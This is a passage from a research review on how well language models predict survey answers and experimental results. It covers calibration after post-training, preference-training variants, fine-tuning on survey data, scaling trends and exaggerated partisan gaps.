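Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) have since repeated the comparison on newer open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, they tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU. They sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average, the expected calibration error, is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. They calculated it for the next-token probabilities and for the percentages the models stated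 when asked how likely each option was to be correct. Each cell gives the base model's figure, then the post-trained model's.

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Error of next-token probabilities | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 69.1 | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.348 → 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 → 79.3 | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.454 → 0.654 |
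| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.456 → 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.521 → 0.677 |

Every model became more accurate and less calibrated. Measured by next-token probabilities, the larger model in each family lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one. But measured by stated percentages, the larger Llama and Qwen models lost more than the smaller ones.

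The chat format, which marks one stretch of text as the user's and the next as the assistant's, caused part of the loss in accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the average error of the post-trained models' next-token probabilities was 0.220 with the format and 0.193 without it. The base models' average error was 0.062, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

The results for stated percentages weaken the argument that direct estimates avoid the problem. However, these percentages measure confidence in a particular answer, and they were 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented the answer as the model's than when it presented the same answer as the user's. A model that estimates public opinion directly isn't judging its own answer, so this bias may not affect its estimate.

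In an older test that comes closer to a direct estimate, described in *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for the probability of "yes" on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20 percent chance happened about 35 to 40 percent of the time, and those it gave 80 percent happened about 60 to 75 percent of the time. But many questions depended on information GPT-4 couldn't have, such as whether the person asking would reach an airport on time, and its sports predictions were well calibrated. Without a base model for comparison, the test can't show whether post-training caused the overconfidence.

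In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question many times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. This method resembles a tally of simulated respondents. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Neither the post-trained models nor the base models that reasoned before answering were reliably calibrated.

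Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the goal of next-token training. Suppose a model gives some answers a probability of 70 percent, but only 60 percent of them are right. Lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, and training should find such a simple improvement. Training that rewards correct or popular replies does not encourage this adjustment. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores encourage confident guessing.

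The damage to calibration seems reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a version of Qwen3-4B already trained with reinforcement learning and gave it further supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate examples. Its average calibration error on seven benchmarks fell to 0.034, about as low as the base models' in the table, although the benchmarks differed. The training data covered the same seven tasks, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to others.

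### Separating variety from closeness to the starting model

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the training goal, which they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). It splits the KL penalty into its two parts. A number $\alpha$ sets how strongly training rewards variety, while $\beta$ now sets only how strongly it favours replies that the starting model would give. The best-scoring model then has odds of

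$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Ordinary preference training sets $\alpha = \beta$. If 60 percent of raters prefer A, the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model answers A 98 percent of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$, 88 percent at 0.2, 69 percent at 0.5 and 60 percent at 1. Raising $\alpha$ while keeping $\beta$ low can preserve variety and still let the model learn from the raters. When the starting model answers A only 10 percent of the time, training with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to 55 percent, while ordinary training with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ raises it only to 14 percent.

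In theory, SPL has the same effect as raising the temperature of an ordinary preference-trained model to $\alpha/\beta$ over whole replies. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and in a long reply the unlikely tokens add up to nonsense. When Mistral 7B, trained with direct preference optimization, wrote stories about a doctor at a temperature of 1.4, some of the text became strings of unrelated words. With $\alpha/\beta$ set to 2, the SPL version wrote varied and mostly readable stories. The two kinds of temperature are the same for a survey answer of a single letter, so rescaling a finished model's predictions should work equally well and needs no retraining. SPL would help more with simulated interviews, where answers are long.

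The main chat experiment used 500 requests, with 16 replies to each. Slocum and colleagues compared three measures of variety with three of quality, and SPL gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine combinations. The starting model was a version of Mistral 7B that had been through instruction tuning but not preference training. Direct preference optimization made its calibration clearly worse on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, while SPL with a high enough ratio improved it. Since both methods began from the same model, this experiment isolates the effect of preference training, which the comparisons of base and finished models can't do.

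More variety makes a single attempt less likely to be right when a question has one right answer. On easy school mathematics problems, the ordinary model was right on 34 percent of single attempts, and SPL with a ratio of 1.1 on 24 percent. But on hard problems with 128 attempts each, SPL found at least one correct answer for 58 percent of problems, and the ordinary model for 49 percent. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from settings between ordinary training and $\alpha = 1$, the value at which a model would reproduce the raters' split.

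They also tested political opinions by having the models write 32 replies to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz. GPT-4o-mini scored how far each reply agreed with the statement. SPL made the replies vary more, but they did not compare the replies with real people's answers, so the proportions of each opinion may be wrong. Even a perfect version of SPL would reproduce the raters' preferences, not the public's opinions.

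### Training on the survey results themselves

Developers can train a model to predict the public's split by using that split as the training target. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this with SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 answer distributions for particular groups. For each group and question, they trained the model to reduce the KL divergence between the survey result and the model's next-token probabilities. The divergence is zero only when the two match, so the best prediction for a 60/40 split is 60/40, and no exponent of $1/\beta$ sharpens it.

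The training questions came from 53 Pew polls and covered 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people earning under 30,000 dollars. Suh and colleagues tested the models on about 500 OpinionQA questions from other Pew polls and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers. For comparison, predicting equal shares for every option gave a distance of 0.178 on OpinionQA and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, and randomly resampling the real respondents gave about 0.03 on both.

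| Base model | OpinionQA, before → after | General Social Survey, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 → 0.102 | 0.196 → 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.187 → 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |

Before the training, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than guessing an equal share for every answer. The paper reports an improvement of up to 46 percent, but these averages work out to 32 to 40 percent on OpinionQA and 39 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. The models therefore improved on new questions and on a survey from another organization.

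In a side experiment, Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on only the most common answer for each group. Its distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, compared with 0.106 when it was trained on the full distribution. Supervised training can therefore also produce a poor forecaster if its examples always give the most common answer.

They also trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had been through RLHF. Before the survey training, it scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than giving every answer an equal share, because it tended to put most of its probability on one letter, such as A, whatever the question. Afterwards it scored 0.109, almost the same as the base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey it still did worse than the base model, scoring 0.148 against 0.121. The survey training therefore reversed most of the harm from post-training on questions in the style of the training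 polls, but less of it on questions from elsewhere.

The gains also extended to new groups. For each group, Suh and colleagues calculated how far training closed the gap between the untrained model's error and the resampling error. For Llama 2 7B, training closed an average of 47 percent of the gap for the 22 groups in the training data and 43 percent for groups outside it. No age group was in the training data, yet the distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. The gains were smallest, at under 30 percent, for Orthodox Christians and people whose race was listed as "other".

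Results varied more on new topics. For the same model, the distance fell by two thirds on a poll about trust in science but by only a quarter on one about guns, which none of the training polls focused on. More data would probably help, but with diminishing returns, since a quarter of the training data already gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement.

### Learning how opinion shifts between groups

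A researcher who has already polled some people can also use their answers directly. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, point out that a model trained to copy a small sample will copy its random errors too. They tested whether a model could match the full survey more closely than its training sample did.

Their method, distribution shift alignment, has two stages. The first fits the model to the sample's answers for each group, much as SubPOP does. The second uses pairs of groups that differ in one trait. Suppose the sample has many young urban women but only ten young rural women. The method uses all the urban-rural pairs in the sample to estimate how answers usually differ between urban and rural people who are otherwise alike. It applies that difference to the prediction for young urban women and trains the model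 to predict the result for young rural women. The prediction for young rural women then depends less on chance variation in the answers of the ten who were sampled.

Huang and colleagues used 20 questions from each of five surveys, two European, two Chinese and one worldwide. They drew samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people and treated the answers of all respondents as the truth. With Qwen3-4B, the average Wasserstein distance from the truth was 0.135 for the sample itself, 0.121 for a model trained as in SubPOP, and 0.106 for distribution shift alignment. It was 0.808 for the model without training on the survey. Depending on the survey, distribution shift alignment was more accurate than the sample for 94 to 99 percent of groups, compared with 48 to 63 percent for training as in SubPOP. With the new method, researchers would need 53 to 69 percent fewer real respondents to reach similar accuracy.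 The advantage nearly disappears with large samples, which are already accurate.

Before distribution shift alignment, Qwen3-32B did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model, with an average distance of 0.942 compared with 0.808. After this training, their average distances fell to 0.103 and 0.106, respectively.

To test the method on new questions and on new populations from eight African countries, Huang and colleagues trained models on part of the World Values Survey from 46 countries. The table gives the Wasserstein distances for Qwen3-32B.

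| Test | No survey training | Training as in SubPOP | Distribution shift alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same countries | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Same questions, new countries | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| New questions and new countries | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.069 |

Both kinds of training helped in every test, but the second stage added less when the test differed more from the training data. Across the three models, it reduced the remaining error by 18 to 21 percent on new questions, but by only 5 to 9 percent when the countries were also new. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences between groups in one population may not apply in another.

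The same problem can arise within a country. The second stage assumes that changing one trait shifts opinion by the same amount regardless of a person's other traits. In the 2024 climate survey, women were more concerned than men overall, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. A model that applied the usual difference between women and men to a small sample of Black women would move their predicted answers in the wrong direction.

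## What more pretraining compute does without post-training

Measuring how scale affects predictions of public opinion requires base models that differ only in how much pretraining they had. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 such models and found that error falls steadily as compute grows. They have much weaker evidence for their forecast that the error could soon approach zero.

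### Eighty-five models trained on the same text

Held, Hall and colleagues had trained the models for an earlier project, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). All 85 have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of filtered web pages, DCLM. They have between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters, and each took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to train.

A developer can spend the same compute on a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly

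$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, so $10^{20}$ operations will train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, or a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion. Held and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of seven budgets. Ziems and colleagues fitted their trends to the best-proportioned model at each budget. Otherwise, a large model that had read too little text might do badly, and they could mistake this for an effect of size.

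The opinion test used the World Values Survey in 17 countries and territories. Seven traits defined each group: country, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. Because base models continue text, the prompt looked like a half-completed questionnaire. In one example, a respondent from Bangladesh has already answered that she is a woman, was born between 1981 and 1996, has a primary education, is working class and very religious, and lives in a rural area. The next question is how important family is in her life.

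Researchers who use next-token probabilities usually look only at the answer letter. Ziems and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Very important". Held and colleagues had compared the two methods on MMLU and found that compute explained 61 percent of the variation in error when they scored whole answers, but only 28 percent when they scored letters. A study that used letters alone could therefore have missed much of the effect of scale.

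### How error falls with compute

For each group and question, the error was the KL divergence between the survey result and the model's prediction. It fell steadily as compute increased, and a fitted line accounts for 85 percent of the variation in error between models ($r^2 = 0.85$). The fit was closer in two other tests, with an $r^2$ of 0.97 for people's choices in psychology experiments and 0.88 for the later answers of Americans in a long-running panel study.

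The $r^2$ measures how closely the models follow the line, not how steep the line is or how accurate the models become. The line is fitted to one model per budget, so it uses about seven points, far fewer than 85. But three quite different tests agree, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with knowledge of public opinion. Models this small are still learning to handle multiple-choice questions, and a model that can't connect a question with its answer options will predict a survey badly regardless of what its training data contained about Bangladesh. Ziems and colleagues considered the 85 models too weak to show how a lower error translates into more correct answers, so they used larger models released by other developers for that.

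### Larger models, country by country

The second part of the study tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. This comparison is less controlled because the models differ in training text and architecture as well as size. Ziems and colleagues gave each model a single score for general ability, based on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and programming. They calculated it using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test results that best separates the models. This score captured 62 percent of the variation in the test results.

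General ability explained 60 percent of the variation in the models' error for Canada, but only 8 percent for Myanmar and 6 percent for Pakistan. For Canada, models with higher test scores made smaller errors, and the correlation was strongest for two tests of common sense (−0.78 and −0.73) and weakest for programming (−0.38). Similarly, in SimBench, competition mathematics scores predicted simulation ability less well than general knowledge scores.

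Ziems and colleagues attribute the differences between countries to the training text. In a random sample of one billion tokens from DCLM, they counted mentions of ten large cities in each of eight countries, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, a name shared by cities in India and Pakistan.

| Country | Mentions of ten large cities |
|---|---|
| Canada | 27,107 |
| China | 15,235 |
| India | 12,601 |
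| Tunisia | 4,215 |
| Libya | 3,862 |
| South Korea | 3,717 |
| Pakistan | 3,627 |
| Myanmar | 761 |

General ability explained the error better for countries whose cities appeared more often in the text used to train the 85 small models. The correlation was 0.7 using the logarithm of the counts, and 0.8 using only the countries' ranks. But there are only eight countries, and Pakistan had the weakest link to general ability even though its cities were mentioned nearly five times as often as Myanmar's. The 35 larger models also learned from other collections, which may cover these countries differently.

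Predictions for a country can improve with scale even when their error is only weakly linked to general ability. In the controlled series, compute explained 90 percent of the variation in the Myanmar error. This is compatible with a weak link across the 35 open models if they were trained on very different amounts of text about Myanmar, which tests of mathematics and common sense wouldn't reveal. When every model is trained on the same collection, more compute also means more text about Myanmar or a larger model to learn from it. Ziems and colleagues conclude that predictions for under-represented populations will improve more slowly, but the city counts predict how closely a country's error tracks general ability, which is different from how fast the error falls.

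Held and colleagues directly measured how fast the same series of models improved at predicting written English from different parts of the world, though not at predicting opinion. Relative to their improvement on American English, the models improved faster on the English of places with more English-speaking internet users (correlation 0.82). This makes it plausible that predictions of opinion also improve faster for well-documented places.

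But some gaps narrowed with scale. On MMLU, the models started out 21 percent worse at the humanities than at science and mathematics, and the gap shrank to 12 percent at the largest compute budget. If models predict one population worse than others today, that gap won't necessarily stay as large.

### How large the remaining errors are

Among the 35 open models, the lowest average KL divergence was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. Ziems and colleagues call these figures relatively high and say they involve significant distortion.

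Machine learning researchers usually calculate KL divergence with natural logarithms, which makes every figure about 0.69 times its value in bits. On that scale, predicting equal shares for the invented survey with a 60/30/10 split scores 0.20, slightly better than the best result for India. Real groups are often less divided, and equal shares would do worse for them. Ziems and colleagues don't give the score for equal shares on the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much information the best models have about these populations.

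The average also can't show what kind of mistake a model makes. For the same invented survey, predictions of 94/4/2 and 16/58/26 both have a KL divergence of about 0.50. The first overestimates the majority's share by 34 points, while the second underestimates it by 44 points and gives the largest share to the wrong answer.

### Would 83 times more compute be enough?

Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar would approach zero with as little as 83 times more compute. The slope of their line for Myanmar is −0.25. If the error falls by 0.25 each time compute grows tenfold, then removing an error of 0.48 takes

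$$10^{0.48/0.25} \approx 83$$

times as much compute. This treats the error as falling in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

The paper's general formula describes a different curve. It relates the logarithm of the error $L$ to the logarithm of compute $C$:

$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha.$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor. With a slope $\beta$ of −0.25, the factor is $10^{-0.25} \approx 0.56$. An 83-fold increase multiplies the error by 0.33, reducing it from 0.48 to about 0.16.

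| Increase in compute | Myanmar error, straight line | Myanmar error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 times | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 times | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 times | −0.52 | 0.05 |

The paper is ambiguous about which curve the slope belongs to. It calls the trends "log-linear", which could mean a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but Held and colleagues use the same term for power laws. The power law is the safer reading because it matches the stated formula and never produces an impossible result. KL divergence can't be negative, so a straight line would have to flatten by the time it reaches zero, and the estimate of 83 times assumes it doesn't flatten sooner.

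Even a perfect model wouldn't reach zero, because the survey itself contains random error. Some groups had as few as 30 respondents. If a model knew the true opinions of everyone in such a group, its average KL divergence from the answers of 30 randomly chosen members, on a question with $k$ options, would still be about

$$\frac{k-1}{2 \times 30},$$

or 0.05 with four options. Larger groups would have a lower limit.

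The calculation also takes its slope from the small models trained on DCLM but its starting error of 0.48 from the best of the 35 open models. One of these, Yi 1.5 34B, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, its training took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, more than 7,000 times the largest budget in the controlled series.

This allows a rough check of the slope. Yi's error for Myanmar was at least 0.48, since no open model did better. If a power law with a slope of −0.25 connected the two sets of models, a model trained with $10^{20}$ operations would have had an error of at least 4.4. Predicting equal shares on a question with ten options gives an error of at most 2.3 in natural logarithms, even if everyone in the group gives the same answer. Small models can do worse than that, but an average of 4.4 would be extremely bad. If the slope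 describes a power law, the improvement probably slowed long before Yi's level of compute, and even 0.16 is an optimistic forecast. Differences in training text could also explain part of the discrepancy, in which case the slope from one set of models doesn't apply to the other.

Ziems and colleagues have some support for long extrapolations. They note that Held predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2 percent, using trends from models trained with at least 300 times less compute. But that forecast extended the trend from the project's own smaller models, while the Myanmar estimate applies the trend from one model series to a model from another series. They advise treating their extrapolations as rough indications of size, not precise forecasts.

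They make a stronger prediction for countries that appear often in the training text, such as Canada and China, where they expect simulation to become more reliable than surveying people. Steady improvement makes simulation more promising for pilot studies there, but it doesn't establish that simulation will become more reliable than surveys. Researchers would still need recent surveys to check whether the models were right.

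### Experiments and changes over time

Scale improved predictions of human behaviour less consistently. The psychology test used Psych-101, the collection of experiments used to train Centaur. In many of them, people repeatedly choose between options with unknown payouts and learn from the results. The best open model predicted 72 percent of choices correctly in one such experiment. Ziems and colleagues again extend the trend to estimate that reaching 90 percent would take about 40 times more compute.

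But for at least a third of the experiments, they don't expect scale alone to improve predictions. These include choices between gambles, where people's attitudes to risk vary from one session to the next, and tasks where people use what they learned in one situation to guess what will happen in another. Larger models may become better at finding the rewarding choice without becoming better at predicting what people choose.

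To check whether the models just needed examples, the team trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments, then tested them on the five tasks that had responded worst to scale. Larger models were significantly better on only one, about differences in people's willingness to wait for a reward. After the same training, larger models did do better on two tasks that had responded well to scale, so a lack of training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

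In the panel study, models received a person's answers from as early as 1986 and predicted an answer the same person gave in 2019. Yi 1.5 34B did best, with 65 percent correct. The fitted trends imply that raising accuracy by another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute, so a steady fall in error doesn't always bring a useful gain in accuracy.

The paper also estimates that accuracy on this test would never exceed 77 percent, which is about where its fitted line relating accuracy to error reaches zero error. But zero error here means complete certainty about every correct answer, which would give 100 percent accuracy. The relationship therefore can't stay linear down to zero error, which is another reason to distrust forecasts that extend these trends that far.

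### Lower error can still mean larger majorities

Base models predict survey answers better with more pretraining compute, at least over the range of the controlled series. GPT-4's base model probably had more compute than GPT-3.5's, which is a reason to expect that it was more accurate. The series is weaker evidence about whether predictions become more extreme, because Ziems and colleagues did not report how much the models overestimated majorities or how their entropy changed with scale.

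A model's KL divergence can fall while its predictions become more extreme, as in the invented comparison of 35/33/32 with 75/20/5. The same could happen across a series of base models, with the first predicting nearly equal shares and later ones overestimating the share for the answer they have learned is popular.

A low average KL divergence limits how often a model can be very overconfident. A prediction of 99/1 for a group that splits 60/40 has a KL divergence of about 1.2 in natural logarithms. If all groups split 60/40, the best open model for India, with an average of 0.23, could make that mistake on at most one question in five, and only if its other predictions were perfect. It therefore can't have given answers as one-sided as text-davinci-003's on most divided questions.

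Ziems and colleagues left out post-trained models because post-training tends to narrow the range of answers. Their results can't show whether it narrows the answers of larger models more, and in SimBench the effect of post-training on accuracy depended strongly on model size. They also can't show what happens at the scale of the strongest commercial systems. Grief-Albert and colleagues say it is unknown whether base models at that scale would still simulate individuals better than post-trained models do.

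Held and colleagues released all their models, so researchers could answer the question about extremeness for smaller models without training new ones. They would calculate the predicted share of each group's most common answer at every compute budget. They could then give models of different sizes the same post-training and repeat the test to see whether scale changes how much post-training narrows the models' answers.

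## Exaggerated differences between political groups and between experimental conditions

Average errors, such as those in the scaling experiments, don't show whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups. A model can predict the national total correctly but greatly overestimate the gap between the parties. Similarly, in a simulated experiment, a model may predict overall support for a policy fairly well but overstate how much an argument changes people's minds.

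### Seven issues and the war in Ukraine

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to simulate answers to seven questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. The researchers combined five levels of ideology, four age bands, two genders and two racial categories into 80 groups, and had the model answer each question 100 times per group. The 56,000 answers cost about $18. For each answer, they prompted the model to give a score for a group member's position and then write a letter to the editor as that person.

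Across ideological groups, the simulated answers typically correlated with the real ones at above 0.85. The model did much worse on differences by age, race and gender. Sanders and colleagues had looked for questions on which those traits mattered and ideology mattered relatively little, so this was a hard test for a model that relies mainly on ideology.

The correlation can be high even if the predicted gaps between groups are the wrong size. If real support for a policy rises from 40 to 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent across the five ideological groups, and a model predicts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the predicted gap between the first and last groups is 80 points, four times the real one. The prompt may also have encouraged strong positions, because it asked for "a clear point of view" and people who write to newspapers probably care more than most people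 do.

GPT-3.5 failed to predict American opinion on the war in Ukraine. Its training data ended in September 2021, five months before the full-scale Russian invasion, so it contained nothing about how Americans reacted. When the prompt asked whether the United States should stay out, the model applied a general pattern of ideological differences that didn't fit this issue. A model with newer data could avoid this mistake just because that data covers the war, so a better score from a later version wouldn't prove that it reasons better about unfamiliar issues.

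### Party gaps in about thirty models

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared many more models on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which had more than 17,000 respondents. They mention 18 models in the abstract of their January 2026 draft, but the tables list about 30. Each model answered in the role of individual respondents, and the team compared its answers with the ones those respondents gave.

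They also used all 30 answers to estimate each real and simulated person's ideal point, which is their position on a single left-right scale. Someone who takes the liberal side on nearly every question is far to the left, and someone with mixed views is near the middle. The distance between the parties on this scale measures how polarized a sample is.

The table gives the share of individual answers the models matched and the typical size of the simulated party gap. Shor and colleagues don't define their polarization figures, but they seem to be the percentage by which the simulated gap exceeds the real one. The table converts these percentages to multiples of the real gap. Cloud models are commercial models that run on the provider's computers. The other classes are mostly open models sorted by size, with micro the smallest.

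| Class of model | Individual answers matched | Party gap, as a multiple of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 67.2% | 2.6 |
| Small | 66.5% | 2.2 |
| Medium | 69.5% | 2.9 |
| Large | 70.1% | 3.6 |
| Cloud | 70.7% | 3.6 |

The classes that predicted individuals best also exaggerated the party gap most. The evidence that size increases this exaggeration is weaker within model families. LG's EXAONE 3.5 predicted a gap 2.1 times the real one at 2.4 billion parameters, 2.2 times at 7.8 billion and 3.9 times at 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, the larger model predicted only a slightly wider gap. In all three families, larger models matched more individual answers.

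Newer versions didn't consistently exaggerate more. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Phi-4 both have 14 billion parameters, and the gap grew from 2.9 times the real one in Phi-3 to 3.7 times in Phi-4, while the share of matched answers hardly changed. But GPT-5 mini's gap was 1.9 times the real one, compared with 2.5 times for the older and smaller GPT-4.1 nano.

All 27 models in this analysis were fairly good at ordering people from left to right, with correlations between simulated and real ideal points of 0.70 to 0.76. They differed much more in how far apart they placed people, and their average squared error ranged from 0.53 to 1.15. Claude 3 Haiku had the second-largest squared error despite being one of the best at matching individual answers, while Tulu 3 8B, one of the worst at matching answers, had the third-smallest.

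### Why simulated parties move apart

In regressions on the simulated answers, Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party for every issue and much less on people's other characteristics, a pattern they call partisan stereotyping. A model can produce this pattern even if its estimates of support in each party are accurate. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy. If each simulated person gives their party's most common answer, support becomes 100 percent among Democrats and zero among Republicans, so a 40-point gap becomes 100 points. Over 30 questions, simulated Democrats repeatedly take the liberal side, which moves their ideal points far to the left.

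The same tendency makes all the simulated respondents agree on questions where the parties have the same majority answer. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated respondents in a Pew Research Center test tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

The errors for each party partly cancel in national totals. GPT-3.5's estimates of national support for the 30 policies were off by 10 points on average. Its average error was 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The average of these three errors, weighted by group size, is about 21 points, or about twice the national error. The model must therefore have often overestimated support in one group while underestimating it in another.

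Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 9 points on national support, the second-lowest of all the models after its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 8. But its median error was 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans, compared with 12 and 25 for the older model, a deterioration that the national figures alone don't reveal.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini

Three OpenAI models in the study span several generations, although two are small, cheap versions.

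| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers matched | 69.9% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Average error in national support (points) | 10.2 | 13.5 | 14.0 |
| Median error for Democrats (points) | 10.4 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Median error for independents (points) | 11.2 | 14.7 | 20.7 |
| Median error for Republicans (points) | 29.2 | 24.2 | 19.0 |

The newer models matched slightly more individuals but predicted national support less accurately. They were more accurate for Republicans and less accurate for independents. Shor and colleagues conclude that models have improved too slowly to suggest that further development will solve these problems. Their evidence supports this for small and fast models, but they did not test the strongest ones available when they wrote.

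The cloud models made 31 percent fewer errors than a rule of always predicting the majority opinion, but this figure may overstate their advantage. Combined with the models' accuracy, it implies that the rule was right only 57 percent of the time, which seems low for questions that include background checks for gun buyers and other popular policies. The rule may have used the most common answer across all 30 issues instead of each issue's own majority. If the average majority was 65 percent, a model that matched 71 percent of answers made only about a sixth fewer errors than a rule based on those majorities would have.

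GPT-5 mini was also overconfident. When the models rated their confidence in each answer, it gave 89 percent of its answers the top rating, but only 72 percent of those were right. GPT-4.1 nano gave the top rating to 43 percent of its answers and was right on 81 percent of those, so its ratings were more useful for deciding which predictions to trust.

Shor and colleagues say that performance is substantially worse for rarer groups such as Black Republicans, but this depends on the measure. GPT-3.5's average error was slightly smaller for the 121 Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points). But it appeared to predict the majority view correctly on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 83 percent for White Republicans.

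### Changing the order of the traits

Shor and colleagues tested how stable GPT-3.5's predictions were by giving it the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest estimate of support was at least 10 points above the lowest. Estimated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 percent. The narrowest range was 6 points, for increasing border patrols.

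The extremes of 100 runs make the problem look larger than it usually is. The standard deviation across runs was 1.3 to 4 points, so two typical orders would differ by only a few points. Some of that variation may come from the model's ordinary randomness, which researchers could measure by running one order many times. Still, a difference of a few points between two model versions means little if their prompts list the traits in different orders. The test used only GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show whether later versions are more stable.

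### Forecasting the results of experiments

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed much more in forecasting experimental results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked both models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. GPT-3.5's correlation was 0.07, so its forecasts hardly distinguished large effects from small ones.

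This is a clear improvement between the two versions, but it comes from a single experiment. The correlation also measures only how well the forecasts followed the pattern of the effects, so it would still have been 0.89 if GPT-4 had doubled every forecast.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a much larger collection of 70 American survey experiments, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. Researchers had registered their plans for every experiment in advance, which limits their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would answer after seeing each version of the experimental material. The team then subtracted the average simulated answer in one condition from the average in another to get a predicted effect.

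*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects, based on 476 effects and 105,165 participants. In the published version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of ordinary people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain most of the success. Leading open models also did well on these experiments.

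But GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to a commentary on the paper by the economist Steve Bickley. Its predictions often showed which of two messages would work better, but not whether the difference would be large enough to matter. Combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than using either alone.

Bickley also notes that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for White and Republican participants. This does not contradict the large errors for Republicans in the Cooperative Election Study, because a model can misjudge a group's opinions and still predict how a message will change them. If a model underestimates Republican support for a policy by 20 points both with and without a message, the error disappears when researchers subtract one estimate from the other.

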